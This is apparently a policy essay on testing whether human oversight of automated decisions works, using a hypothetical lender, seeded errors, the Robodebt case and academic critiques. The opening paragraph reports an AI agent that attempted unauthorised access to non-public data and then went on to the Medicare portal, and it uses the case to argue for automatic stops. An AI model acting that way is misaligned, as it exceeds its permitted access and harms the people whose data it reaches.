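Information Age reports that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian body before it turned to the Medicare portal. IMDA recommends stopping an agent and alerting a supervisor when the agent attempts unauthorised access. Such a stop could have halted this agent before it reached the portal, if the failed attempt had been detected. The stop would have to be automatic, since no team of people could watch billions of runs.

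The 30 days between the discovery and the email depended on who had to inform the people affected, how soon and by what means, so better monitoring would not have shortened the delay. The lender should settle these points before its agent starts work. If the agent opens a file it is not authorized to access, a named employee should have a deadline for telling the applicant, and should call if a letter gets no reply.

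## Measuring whether the oversight works

After a year of review, the hypothetical lender can show an auditor the names of its 16 reviewers, their training certificates, a log with a decision for every application, and an override rate of just under 5%. All of these records could be accurate even if the reviewers introduce more errors than they correct. To find out whether they do, the lender has to test them on cases where it knows the right answer.

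### What the usual records leave out

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast checklists with tests of what overseers actually do in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* An auditor with a checklist asks whether overseers have received training, information about automation bias and a stop button. The lender could tick all three boxes before anyone had reviewed an application. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, especially if auditors accept justifications that an organisation writes afterwards.

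Having a named reviewer is little evidence that oversight works. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically recovered supposed welfare overpayments from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for validating the debt notices. Many processed them without proper review, partly because targets rewarded volume, according to EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A log of their approvals would presumably have looked complete despite this.

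A low override rate can mean that the model is good, that reviewers are inattentive, or that they see the errors and leave them alone. Poland's employment services used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That would be the ideal rate for a system that is right 95% of the time, but if VioGén were right only 80% of the time, officers would be leaving at least three quarters of its errors uncorrected.

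### The error formula and the break-even point

Three rates determine whether review reduces errors:

- *e* is the model's error rate, the share of its recommendations that are wrong.
- *h* is the catch rate, the share of those wrong recommendations that reviewers correct.
- *f* is the false override rate, the share of correct recommendations that reviewers change to wrong ones.

The share of final decisions that are wrong is then

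e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

The first part is the errors that reviewers miss, and the second is the errors they introduce. Without review, the share would simply be *e*. Review therefore reduces errors only if the reviewers correct more than they spoil, which means

h > f(1 − e)/e

Suppose the officers fully review all 20,000 applications, catch 40% of the model's errors, and wrongly change 3% of its correct recommendations. They fix 400 of the 1,000 errors but introduce 570 new ones, so the lender makes 1,170 wrong decisions a month instead of 1,000. To break even, the officers would have to catch 57% of the errors or wrongly change no more than about 2.1% of the correct recommendations.

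Each percentage point of false overrides cancels out 19 points of catch rate, because the model makes 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one. The officers' override rate does not reveal the problem. They override 970 recommendations a month, or 4.85%, and an auditor who knew that the model was wrong in 5% of cases might take the closeness of the two rates as a good sign.

A manager who sees the 40% catch rate might tell the officers to override more readily. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which people gather evidence until they have enough to intervene. If officers intervene on less evidence, both the catch rate and the false override rate rise. If the catch rate rose to 50% and the false override rate to 5%, the lender would have 1,450 wrong decisions. Giving officers better evidence, such as a payslip next to the figure the model took from it,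 can raise the catch rate without raising the false override rate.

### Weighting the errors

The formula gives all errors equal weight. If a model error does on average *k* times as much harm as an error a reviewer introduces, the break-even catch rate is divided by *k*. With *k* = 2, the lender's officers would need to catch only 28.5% of the model's errors.

Counting each kind of error separately is more accurate. Suppose the 400 corrections fix 250 wrongful refusals and 150 wrongful approvals, while the 570 false overrides create 500 wrongful refusals and 70 wrongful approvals.

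| Wrong decisions per month | Model alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 600 | 850 |
| Wrongful approvals | 400 | 320 |
| Total, all errors equal | 1,000 | 1,170 |
| Total, each wrongful approval counted four times | 2,200 | 2,130 |

The officers are too cautious here. They prevent 80 bad loans a month but also refuse 250 more people who would have repaid. That is worthwhile only if a wrongful approval does more than about three times as much harm as a wrongful refusal.

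No statistic can determine how much weight to give a bad loan relative to a wrongful refusal. The lender has an interest in the choice because it loses money on a bad loan, while the applicant bears most of the harm of a wrongful refusal. The lender should choose the weights before it sees the results and record its reasons.

### Seeded errors

A lender can estimate its catch rate by placing outputs it knows are wrong among the real cases. It might invent an applicant with payslips and bank statements, attach a recommendation based on a misread income, and put the file into an officer's queue. The error counts as caught if the officer corrects the recommendation.

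Suppose the officers catch 24 of 60 seeded errors in a month, or 40%. With so few cases, luck affects the result. This uncertainty is commonly expressed as a 95% confidence interval, calculated so that 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. Here it runs from about 29% to 53% (by the Wilson method, which suits small samples). The whole range is below the break-even rate of 57%, so the lender has good evidence that its review adds errors, provided the false override rate really is 3%.

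Even if the officers catch all 100 seeded errors, their true miss rate could still be about 3%, because officers who miss 3% of errors would have a 5% chance of catching all 100. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the miss rate after a perfect score is three divided by the number of tests. At a 3% miss rate, the officers would miss 30 of the lender's 1,000 monthly errors.

Reviewing 60 seeded files takes about six hours at six minutes each, and writing them takes additional time. The seeded files raise the share of wrong recommendations in the queue only from 5% to 5.3%, so they hardly change how often officers see an error. The lender would need around 370 files, or six months of seeding at this rate, to narrow the interval to about five percentage points either side of 40%.

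The same 60 files are far too few to judge individual officers, because each of the 16 gets only about four. If every officer had a true catch rate of 40%, about two of the 16 would miss all four by chance. A manager who disciplined those two would be punishing them for bad luck and would give the other officers a reason to try to spot the test files.

### Threat image projection at airports

Airport security already uses this method, called threat image projection, in daily work. Software inserts realistic but fictional threats, such as a knife, into the X-ray images that screeners examine, at unpredictable intervals. Screeners find out immediately whether they spotted the threat. EDPS recommends the technique as a model for AI oversight because the unpredictable tests discourage complacency and the feedback helps people improve.

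The precedent shows that an organisation can test people during routine work without interrupting it, but it is weaker evidence that loan officers would benefit as much. A screener searches every image for the same few kinds of object, and when the software has inserted a knife, nobody can dispute that it is there. A lender can be equally certain that a payslip was misread, but not about the right decision on an applicant whose finances are borderline. A file can't be used as a seeded error if experienced officers disagree about the right answer.

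### The limits of seeding

Seeded errors may be easier to catch than real ones, because people tend to invent errors that they would notice themselves. Copying the model's past errors only partly solves this, because the lender knows only about the ones someone noticed. Suppose officers catch 70% of misread incomes but only 20% of errors about irregular earnings. If misread incomes make up 90% of the seeded errors but 40% of the real ones, and errors about irregular earnings make up the rest, the test gives a catch rate of 65%, while the true rate is 40%. The lender should match the mix of seeded errors to the real mix as well as it can and report the catch rate for each kind of error.

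Testing may also make reviewers more vigilant. If the lender tests during only one month of the year, officers who know which month it is will read more carefully then, and the measured detection rate will be too high for the other eleven months. Seeding a small number of errors throughout the year avoids this. If that keeps officers more alert all year, applicants benefit and the measured rate still reflects the reviews they receive. The lender should tell officers that it seeds errors, but not when, and check that the test files don't share a quirk that makes them recognizable.

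The most serious risk is that a reviewer misses a seeded error and it affects a real person. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), is therefore stricter than airports are. Its non-binding guide to the EU AI Act suggests that providers build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces wrong outputs, and make it available only in test environments. Deployers would use it before release and in training. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor must mark it as wrong and enter the correct one.

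EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests regularly injecting anomalies in "red team" tests whenever this would not impair the operators' performance or affect individuals. It also suggests recording how accurately and quickly the operators respond each time.

The two positions suit different systems. A hospital should keep deliberate errors out of live treatment, but the lender can put test files in its live queue if every test applicant is entirely fictional. It should never put a false recommendation on a real application and rely on someone to correct it afterwards. Each test file needs a hidden mark that makes the letter and payment systems reject it, and an employee should check every day that all test files have been removed from the queue. The lender should also exclude test files from the data it uses to retrain the model.

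A test environment can still help the lender understand why officers miss errors. If they catch 80% of the errors in an announced test but only 40% of similar ones in the daily queue, they know how to find them, and the lender should look at their workload before adding more training.

### Blind second review

Seeding only measures how officers handle errors that the lender thought of. To find other errors, the lender can have a second experienced officer decide a random sample of real applications without seeing the model's recommendation or the first officer's decision. The EDPS calls this a parallel form of the "four-eyes principle". In the sequential form, the second person confirms or challenges the first person's decision. The parallel form is better for measurement because the first decision can't anchor the second officer's judgment.

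The second officer makes mistakes too, so the lender can't count every disagreement as an error by the model. In a sample of 400 applications, the model is wrong about 20 and right about 380. A second officer who is wrong in 5% of cases would reject about 19 of the correct recommendations, almost as many as the real errors. The lender needs someone with the whole file to settle the disagreements, without knowing which answer came from the model.

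Even then, the sample contains only 20 errors. If the first officers caught eight of them, the 95% interval for their catch rate would run from 22% to 61%, which includes the break-even rate. Rereading the 400 files also takes 40 hours, compared with six hours for 60 seeded ones. Seeding gives a more precise estimate, but of how well officers catch artificial errors rather than real ones. The errors that the first officers missed and second review found are also excellent material for new seeded files, since they have already proved hard to spot.

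For a decision with only two outcomes, the lender can find out with less work whether review helps overall. Every override either corrects an error or creates one, so review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. Suppose the lender checks a random sample of 200 of its 970 monthly overrides and finds that 83 were right and 117 were wrong. The 95% interval for the share that were right is 35% to 48%, which is entirely below half, so the officers are very probably adding more errors than they correct, whatever the exact values of *e*, *h* and *f*.

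The lender should mix these 200 files into the random sample so that the second officer can't guess which ones are overrides. Reviewing all 600 files takes 60 hours, a little under half of one reviewer's month. The override sample can't replace the other tests, because an officer who made three obvious corrections a month and ignored everything else would get a perfect score on it.

These checks all compare decisions with the judgement of experienced officers, because the lender can't observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. If every officer shares a mistaken belief about self-employed applicants, a second reviewer will repeat the mistake.

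EDPS also objects that sampling happens after the decision, when the harm may already have occurred, and that it doesn't help applicants outside the sample. The lender can reduce both problems by sampling before it sends the decisions, and by sampling more heavily where the model is unsure or where a small group of applicants might otherwise barely appear. It then has to weight the results to match the real mix of applications before it calculates an overall rate.

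### Comparing the model, the officers and both together

The first two methods show only whether review improves on the model. To learn whether the model improves on the officers, the lender has to compare three sets of decisions on the same applications: the model's, the officers' without the model, and the officers' with it.

If officers record their own judgement before they see the recommendation, the lender already has all three. It then only needs reliable answers for a sample of applications. Suppose a panel of senior officers agrees on the right decision for 1,000 applications. The model was wrong about 50 of them, while the officers were wrong about 80 in their first judgements and 58 in their final decisions. The officers make fewer errors with the model than without it, but the model alone would make fewer still.

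The gap between 50 and 58 is small enough to be chance, so the lender shouldn't remove its reviewers on this evidence. It should collect a larger sample and analyze each type of application separately, because officers might improve decisions about applicants with no credit history and make the others worse.

Officers may also do worse in their first judgements than they would alone, because they may take less care when they know the model's answer comes next. The EDPS suggests periodically testing operators without the system, which would give a fairer measure of their unaided performance.

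Langer and colleagues caution that testing people properly requires expertise in research methods, that results may not carry over to another setting, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests after system updates or staff changes. They suggest combining tests with checklists, for example by adding tests where a checklist doesn't give a clear answer. For a lender of this size, seeding and second review take about 66 of roughly 2,000 reviewing hours a month, which is too little to justify skipping them. A lender with 500 applications a month could seed five files a month and have its first 60 results after a year.

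### What guidance and draft standards ask for

The EDPS wrote its 2026 checklist for the EU's own institutions to assess themselves, not as a test of legal compliance. The checklist comes closer to measurement than most official texts on oversight. In it, the EDPS asks for performance indicators, such as the error detection rate and override frequency, and for regular reports on them to management. It also asks that outside audits cover the operators' role as well as the software.

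The two indicators are not equally useful. Any lender can read the override frequency from its log, but it can calculate the error detection rate only if it knows about the errors that reviewers missed. An organisation in a hurry will report only the override frequency. The checklist sets no minimum for either indicator.

EDPS gives 10% as an example sample rate for reviews of decision logs and says the sample should include both positive and negative outcomes. At the lender, that means 2,000 entries a month. Reading the officer's reason in each would be manageable, but deciding all 2,000 applications again would take 200 hours, so the lender should use a smaller sample for blind review.

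Formal standards are less advanced. A European standard on human oversight is being prepared to support the AI Act, and DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has separate entries for awareness of automation bias and for testing for it, which goes further than Article 14 of the Act, where only awareness is mentioned. The section on testing is less than a page long, so it is unlikely to set out a detailed method.

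According to DIN, the draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A lender that buys its model may therefore have to ask the vendor what the tests found, and whether the people tested resembled its own officers. DIN lists 7 October 2026 as the end of the public consultation, and the text may still change.

ISO and IEC are working on international guidance for human oversight. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists a November 2025 draft, numbered 42105, that was open for consultation until 16 February 2026. Deployers that need to test their reviewers now will have to choose their own methods and pass marks.

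### Results that call for action

The lender should decide how it will respond to bad results before it runs the tests, because afterwards it can always find a reason to delay. The right response depends on the pattern of results.

| Result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Officers catch most errors in an announced test but few in the daily queue | Too little time or fading attention | Redesign the workload or the screen |
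| They miss one kind of error in both | Missing knowledge or missing documents | Retrain the officers, or show them the document |
| More than half of the sampled overrides are wrong | Overrides on weak grounds | Retrain the officers with examples and tighten the guidance |
| The catch rate stays below break-even after these changes | Review doesn't suit these decisions | Stop counting review as a safeguard and redesign the process |
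| The model's error rate doubles | A faulty update or a new kind of applicant | Suspend the model for the affected applications |

The last row needs its own trigger because the break-even rule is misleading when a model gets worse. If *e* rose from 5% to 10%, the break-even catch rate would fall from 57% to 27%. The same officers, still catching 40% of errors, would now cut wrong decisions from 2,000 to 1,740 a month. Review would appear to be working, even though 570 more applicants a month would receive a wrong decision than before. The EDPS checklist says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm shouldn't be in use until someone has fixed it.

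The checklist also calls for a formal "stop-the-line" authority, so that operators can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal when they suspect a systemic fault. At the lender, an officer who finds three misread payslips in a morning can stop the model before helping to find the cause. A false alarm would delay some applications by a day.

Suspending the model also carries risk. In the example above, officers made 80 errors per 1,000 applications when working alone, compared with 58 when they used the model. The lender should therefore suspend it only for the applications that the fault affects, if it can identify them. Before switching the model back on, the lender should repeat the seeded tests with the repaired version, because officers who have learned to look for the old fault may overlook a new one.

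## When human review is the wrong safeguard

Better reviewers can't fix every fault. Suppose the lender's model works as designed, but its cut-off for approving a loan breaks a consumer protection law. An officer with enough time and every document would still confirm unlawful refusals. Seeded errors wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the lender would write them assuming the cut-off was right.

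### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argues that such policies can benefit the agency more than the public. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, some restrict fully automated decisions, some tell officials to keep their discretion to depart from an algorithm's output, and some require human input to be "meaningful".

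These oversight policies all assume that people can catch a system's mistakes, and Green's first objection is that the evidence mostly suggests they can't. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click to approve each one. Letting officials override the system helps only if they override the right outputs, and in experiments they often override the wrong ones. Attempts to make human input meaningful tend to rely on explanations and training, which haven't reliably helped people notice a machine's mistakes.

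His second objection follows from the first. An ineffective reviewer may be worse than none, because once a policy counts her as protection, an agency can use her to justify a system that it couldn't defend on its merits. If the system then harms someone, the vendor can reply that its tool only gives advice, and the agency that its staff make the final decision.

The second objection is harder to prove because it assumes that agencies would face tougher questions without a reviewer, when some would probably deploy the system anyway. The first has exceptions, such as the call workers in Allegheny County who corrected many faulty scores, so the claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong. Green's proposal requires only the more defensible claim that nobody should rely on people to oversee algorithms without testing whether they can.

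He proposes a two-stage process that would make institutions, rather than individual reviewers, mainly responsible for oversight. First, the agency must justify using an algorithm for this kind of decision at all, and must support any human oversight it proposes with empirical evidence. Then the public must be able to review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency may adopt the system only if it wins approval. An agency that can't show that its reviewers catch errors would have to justify the system without relying on them.

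A private lender could easily adopt the first stage by running its seeded tests on old applications and launching the model only after it has the results. It has no electorate to ask, so the second stage would need a substitute, such as a regulator.

Human review is still the usual safeguard. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that it is quickly becoming the default in US policy on AI in government.

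### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how human operators do the same for complex systems. When a system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame for behaviour she had little control over, which protects the reputations of the system and the company behind it.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open and coolant drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the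 emergency pumps.

Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she points out that the headline left out the people who had designed the control room and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe.

She also discusses the Tempe crash, though she wrote before the criminal case ended. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The concept fits this case less well because the operator had some control and didn't use it. But Uber's poor supervision contributed to the crash, and the operator was the only one who faced criminal punishment.

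The lender can check for a crumple zone by comparing what each person is held responsible for with what that person can see and change. It's fair to hold an officer responsible for reading the file and giving an honest reason, but not for the cut-off, the model or the number of files in her queue. The lender should name a manager who is responsible for those.

### Humanwashing

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of greenwashing to human oversight used as reassurance. Humanwashing means mentioning a human to put a system in the best possible light without disclosing its downsides.

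They blame the word "loop" for part of the confusion. In robotics, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine, so a person in that loop can see the effect of one instruction and correct the next. But when a loan officer refuses an applicant, the applicant goes away and the officer never learns whether the refusal was right. In everyday speech, being "in the loop" only means being kept informed, so a company can use the phrase for someone who just receives information and let customers imagine that person is in control.

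The law can give companies a reason to claim that a human was involved. Wilson and colleagues point to the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which left out systems where a human played a role. They overstate a similar point about the GDPR. When a human is involved in a decision, the person it affects loses the special protections for solely automated decisions but keeps their other data rights.

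To spot humanwashing, the paper suggests asking whether the human helps train the system or takes part in its decisions, what effect the human is supposed to have, and whether anyone has evidence of that effect. If the human in a decision system has no evident effect, the paper treats it as probable humanwashing. That seems too quick, because a small firm may have good reviewers but never have studied their effect. The paper also presents no new data, so it can't show how common the practice is. Its questions are still useful for reading a vendor's brochure or the ASEAN Guide's own categories, which describe who acts but not whether that person makes a difference.

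### Robodebt and the faulty rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme had a fault in the rule itself. People on welfare had to report their income every fortnight. The government took each person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with those reports. If the figures didn't match, the system automatically raised a debt, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* describes. (The software followed fixed rules and didn't learn from data, but a learning system can apply a bad rule just as faithfully.)

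Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no income while she is on benefits. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system calculates that she failed to report A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights. The social security researcher Peter Whiteford, in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, says the method assumed stable earnings throughout the year, and that experts had long known many recipients' earnings varied.

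The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that averaging, as used to raise debts, was inaccurate and did not comply with the Social Security Act. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that the Department of Social Services received legal advice in November 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The commission found no evidence that the department passed this advice on at the time to the Department of Human Services, which had developed the scheme. About 526,000 people received debt notices.

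Careful review of each case could have fixed some of this. An official with the woman's payslips would have seen that her reports were correct and dropped the matter. Where payslips showed real unreported income, the official could have calculated a debt on a lawful basis. But staff had already reviewed roughly 20,000 mismatches for each year in question, according to extracts from the commission's report that Self-Employed Australia reposted. At 20,000 a year, 526,000 cases would have taken about 26 years. Such a review would also replace averaging rather than check it, because the official would be doing the calculation that averaging was meant to avoid.

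An official who had only the tax record and the woman's reports could have done much less. The official could have confirmed that 26,000 divided by 26 is 1,000 and approved the debt. Better training would have improved her arithmetic, and she might have doubted the method, but she had no power to withdraw it.

The scheme continued even though the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. It took until November 2019, five years after the legal advice, for the government to announce that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. It settled a class action in 2020 and reduced the debts to zero, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary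 by Australia's financial regulator, APRA.

### What else a human can do

Green judges reviewers mainly by whether they improve decisions. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that correcting errors is only one of several roles a human can have. A human can also keep a service running when the machine fails, slow the process down, treat people with dignity, answer for the outcome, or help people deal with the system. The professors want lawmakers to specify the role, because each needs different skills and powers.

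A reviewer who can't detect the error can still fill some of these roles, and slowing decisions down is the one that holds up best. If an official had needed to handle every Robodebt file at the old pace, the government could have raised at most about 20,000 unlawful debts a year, even if no official had noticed a problem. Officers who can still assess loans unaided also allow the lender to stay open while it repairs its model, though someone else may have to discover the fault. Answering for the outcome holds up worst, because a reviewer blamed for an error she couldn't see is in Elish's crumple zone.

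Another reply is that people are owed a human who can hear them, regardless of the effect on accuracy. Reuben Binns has argued that justice in individual cases requires human judgement, because an algorithm can only treat a person as one of a type. Aziz Huq doubts that there is a general right to a human decision and thinks a right to a well-calibrated machine might serve people better. *Humans in the Loop* (2025), from the US advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, calls for human involvement in individual decisions. It also calls for the people whom AI affects, such as current recipients of benefits, to have meaningful input into decisions about the AI.

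Hearing from the people affected can reveal errors that the file doesn't show. A refused applicant might tell the officer that the large debt on her bank statement was her brother's and that he has repaid it. This doesn't help with wrongful approvals, because nobody complains about them. It also helps little when the rule itself is unlawful, because an official who has to apply the rule can't act on the objection. CDT's wider demand could have exposed Robodebt's fault, since almost any casual worker could have explained that her pay varied from one fortnight to the next. The commission likewise recommended consulting advocacy groups and frontline staff before changing such programmes.

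Johann Laux (2024), a researcher at Oxford, starts from Green's premise that overseers are fallible and tries to design oversight that allows for their mistakes. He distinguishes people who take part in making a decision from those who correct it afterwards, and proposes six principles borrowed from democratic government: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited powers, accountability that courts can enforce, and transparency. At the lender, two officers might have to agree on large loans, and permission to use the model might lapse every six months unless the latest tests supported renewing it.

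A second officer will probably miss the same error as the first if nothing in the file reveals it. Gaube and colleagues, who include Laux, accept that people's ability to detect errors depends on whether the errors are detectable. The other principles are more likely to expose a faulty rule. If the agency had been required to justify averaging income in public, and again at each renewal, it would have had to explain how a yearly total could prove what someone earned in a given fortnight.

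The government might have explained Robodebt badly and carried on. Ministers, government lawyers and a tribunal failed to stop it for years. This is a problem for both Green and Laux, who rely on institutions to do what individuals can't. To make warnings harder to lose, the commission recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and attach any legal advice on that question. Terry Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, thinks the reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes.

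### The alternatives compared

Several safeguards don't depend on a reviewer noticing an error in a file. The table shows what each one prevents and how it applies to Robodebt.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What gets past it | Effect on Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not deploying | Every harm from the system | The errors of whatever process remains | No automated debts |
| Narrowing the use | Harm in the cases the deployer excludes | Errors in the remaining cases | Averaging could have flagged files for checking without proving a debt |
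| Testing before deployment | Faults that the test data can reveal | Later changes, and legal faults that nobody asks about | A comparison with real payslips would have exposed the inaccuracy |
| Appeal and redress | Lasting harm to people who complain | Harm to everyone else | Tribunal rulings helped individuals only |
| Independent audit | Continued use of a bad rule or a biased model | Harm before the audit, and afterwards if the auditor has no power | An audit could have halted the scheme years earlier |
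| Liability | Careless deployment, by making it expensive | Harm that victims can't prove or afford to pursue | It brought repayment, after years of harm |

Refusing to deploy a model can also cause harm. In the lender's panel sample, the officers were wrong in 8% of their first judgements and the model in 5%. At those rates, dropping the model would raise wrong decisions from 1,000 a month to 1,600.

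Narrowing the model's use to applicants with a credit history looks better. The 2,000 applicants without one receive 300 of the model's 1,000 wrong recommendations. If officers decided those applications without the model and were wrong 8% of the time, they would make 160 errors, and the total would fall to 860. This would take 200 hours a month, compared with 2,000 for reviewing everything. These files may well be harder than average, but the change reduces errors as long as officers get fewer than 15% of them wrong.

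Tests should use the deployer's own cases. Kashyap points out that a bank can't use a model's results on English-language data to judge how the model reads loan files in Bahasa Indonesia. If the supplier won't disclose its test results and the model's known limitations, he advises the institution to test more, narrow the use or decline to rely on the system. Preset limits, such as a cap on daily refusals, can contain a sudden failure that the tests missed, but they wouldn't stop a bad rule that runs steadily from the first day.

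Appeals work better when someone reads the rulings together. The Robodebt commission recommended a system for alerting senior officials to tribunal decisions with wider legal significance, so that one person's successful appeal could change the rule for everyone. It also wanted government to make its business rules and algorithms available for independent expert scrutiny, and to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the Australian government accepted 56 recommendations at least in principle, but promised only to consider the legal framework and the audit body.

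Liability has to fall on an organisation that can change the system. If a lender could pass a claim on to the loan officer who signed a refusal, it would have less reason to fix its model.

### What a voluntary guide can supply

The ASEAN Guide can help most with the safeguards that a deployer controls. A lender that follows the Guide's risk assessment honestly may conclude that it shouldn't use a model, or should use it only for some applicants, and it is free to test the model first. The Guide also recommends keeping records for audits and for answering people who challenge a decision, so a willing company could build its own appeals process on that advice.

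An unwilling company can ignore the Guide entirely. The Guide gives rejected loan applicants no right to appeal, auditors no power to enter a lender's offices, and courts no basis for awarding compensation. Its accountability principle makes deployers answerable for their systems' decisions, but victims need national law to enforce that. Fong calls the Guide largely preventive and recommends more attention to legal recourse after harm, though her examples are mostly about deliberate misuse and copyright. She adds that some member states lack the basic laws that such recourse would need.

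Enforcement is also uneven. In the World Bank's 2021 rule-of-law figures, which Fong cites, ASEAN's high-income members averaged the 89th percentile worldwide and its upper-middle-income members about the 57th. Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam were all below the 50th. Vietnam has since made deployers liable for damage from high-risk systems, but people there will still need courts that can apply the rule.

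Contracts can make some of the voluntary advice binding. Kashyap wants institutions to require advance notice of model updates, a deadline for reporting incidents, cooperation with inspections and a right to suspend use. A lender could enforce those terms against its supplier under ordinary commercial law, without waiting for an AI statute. But a loan applicant isn't a party to the contract and would usually have to rely on the lender to enforce it.
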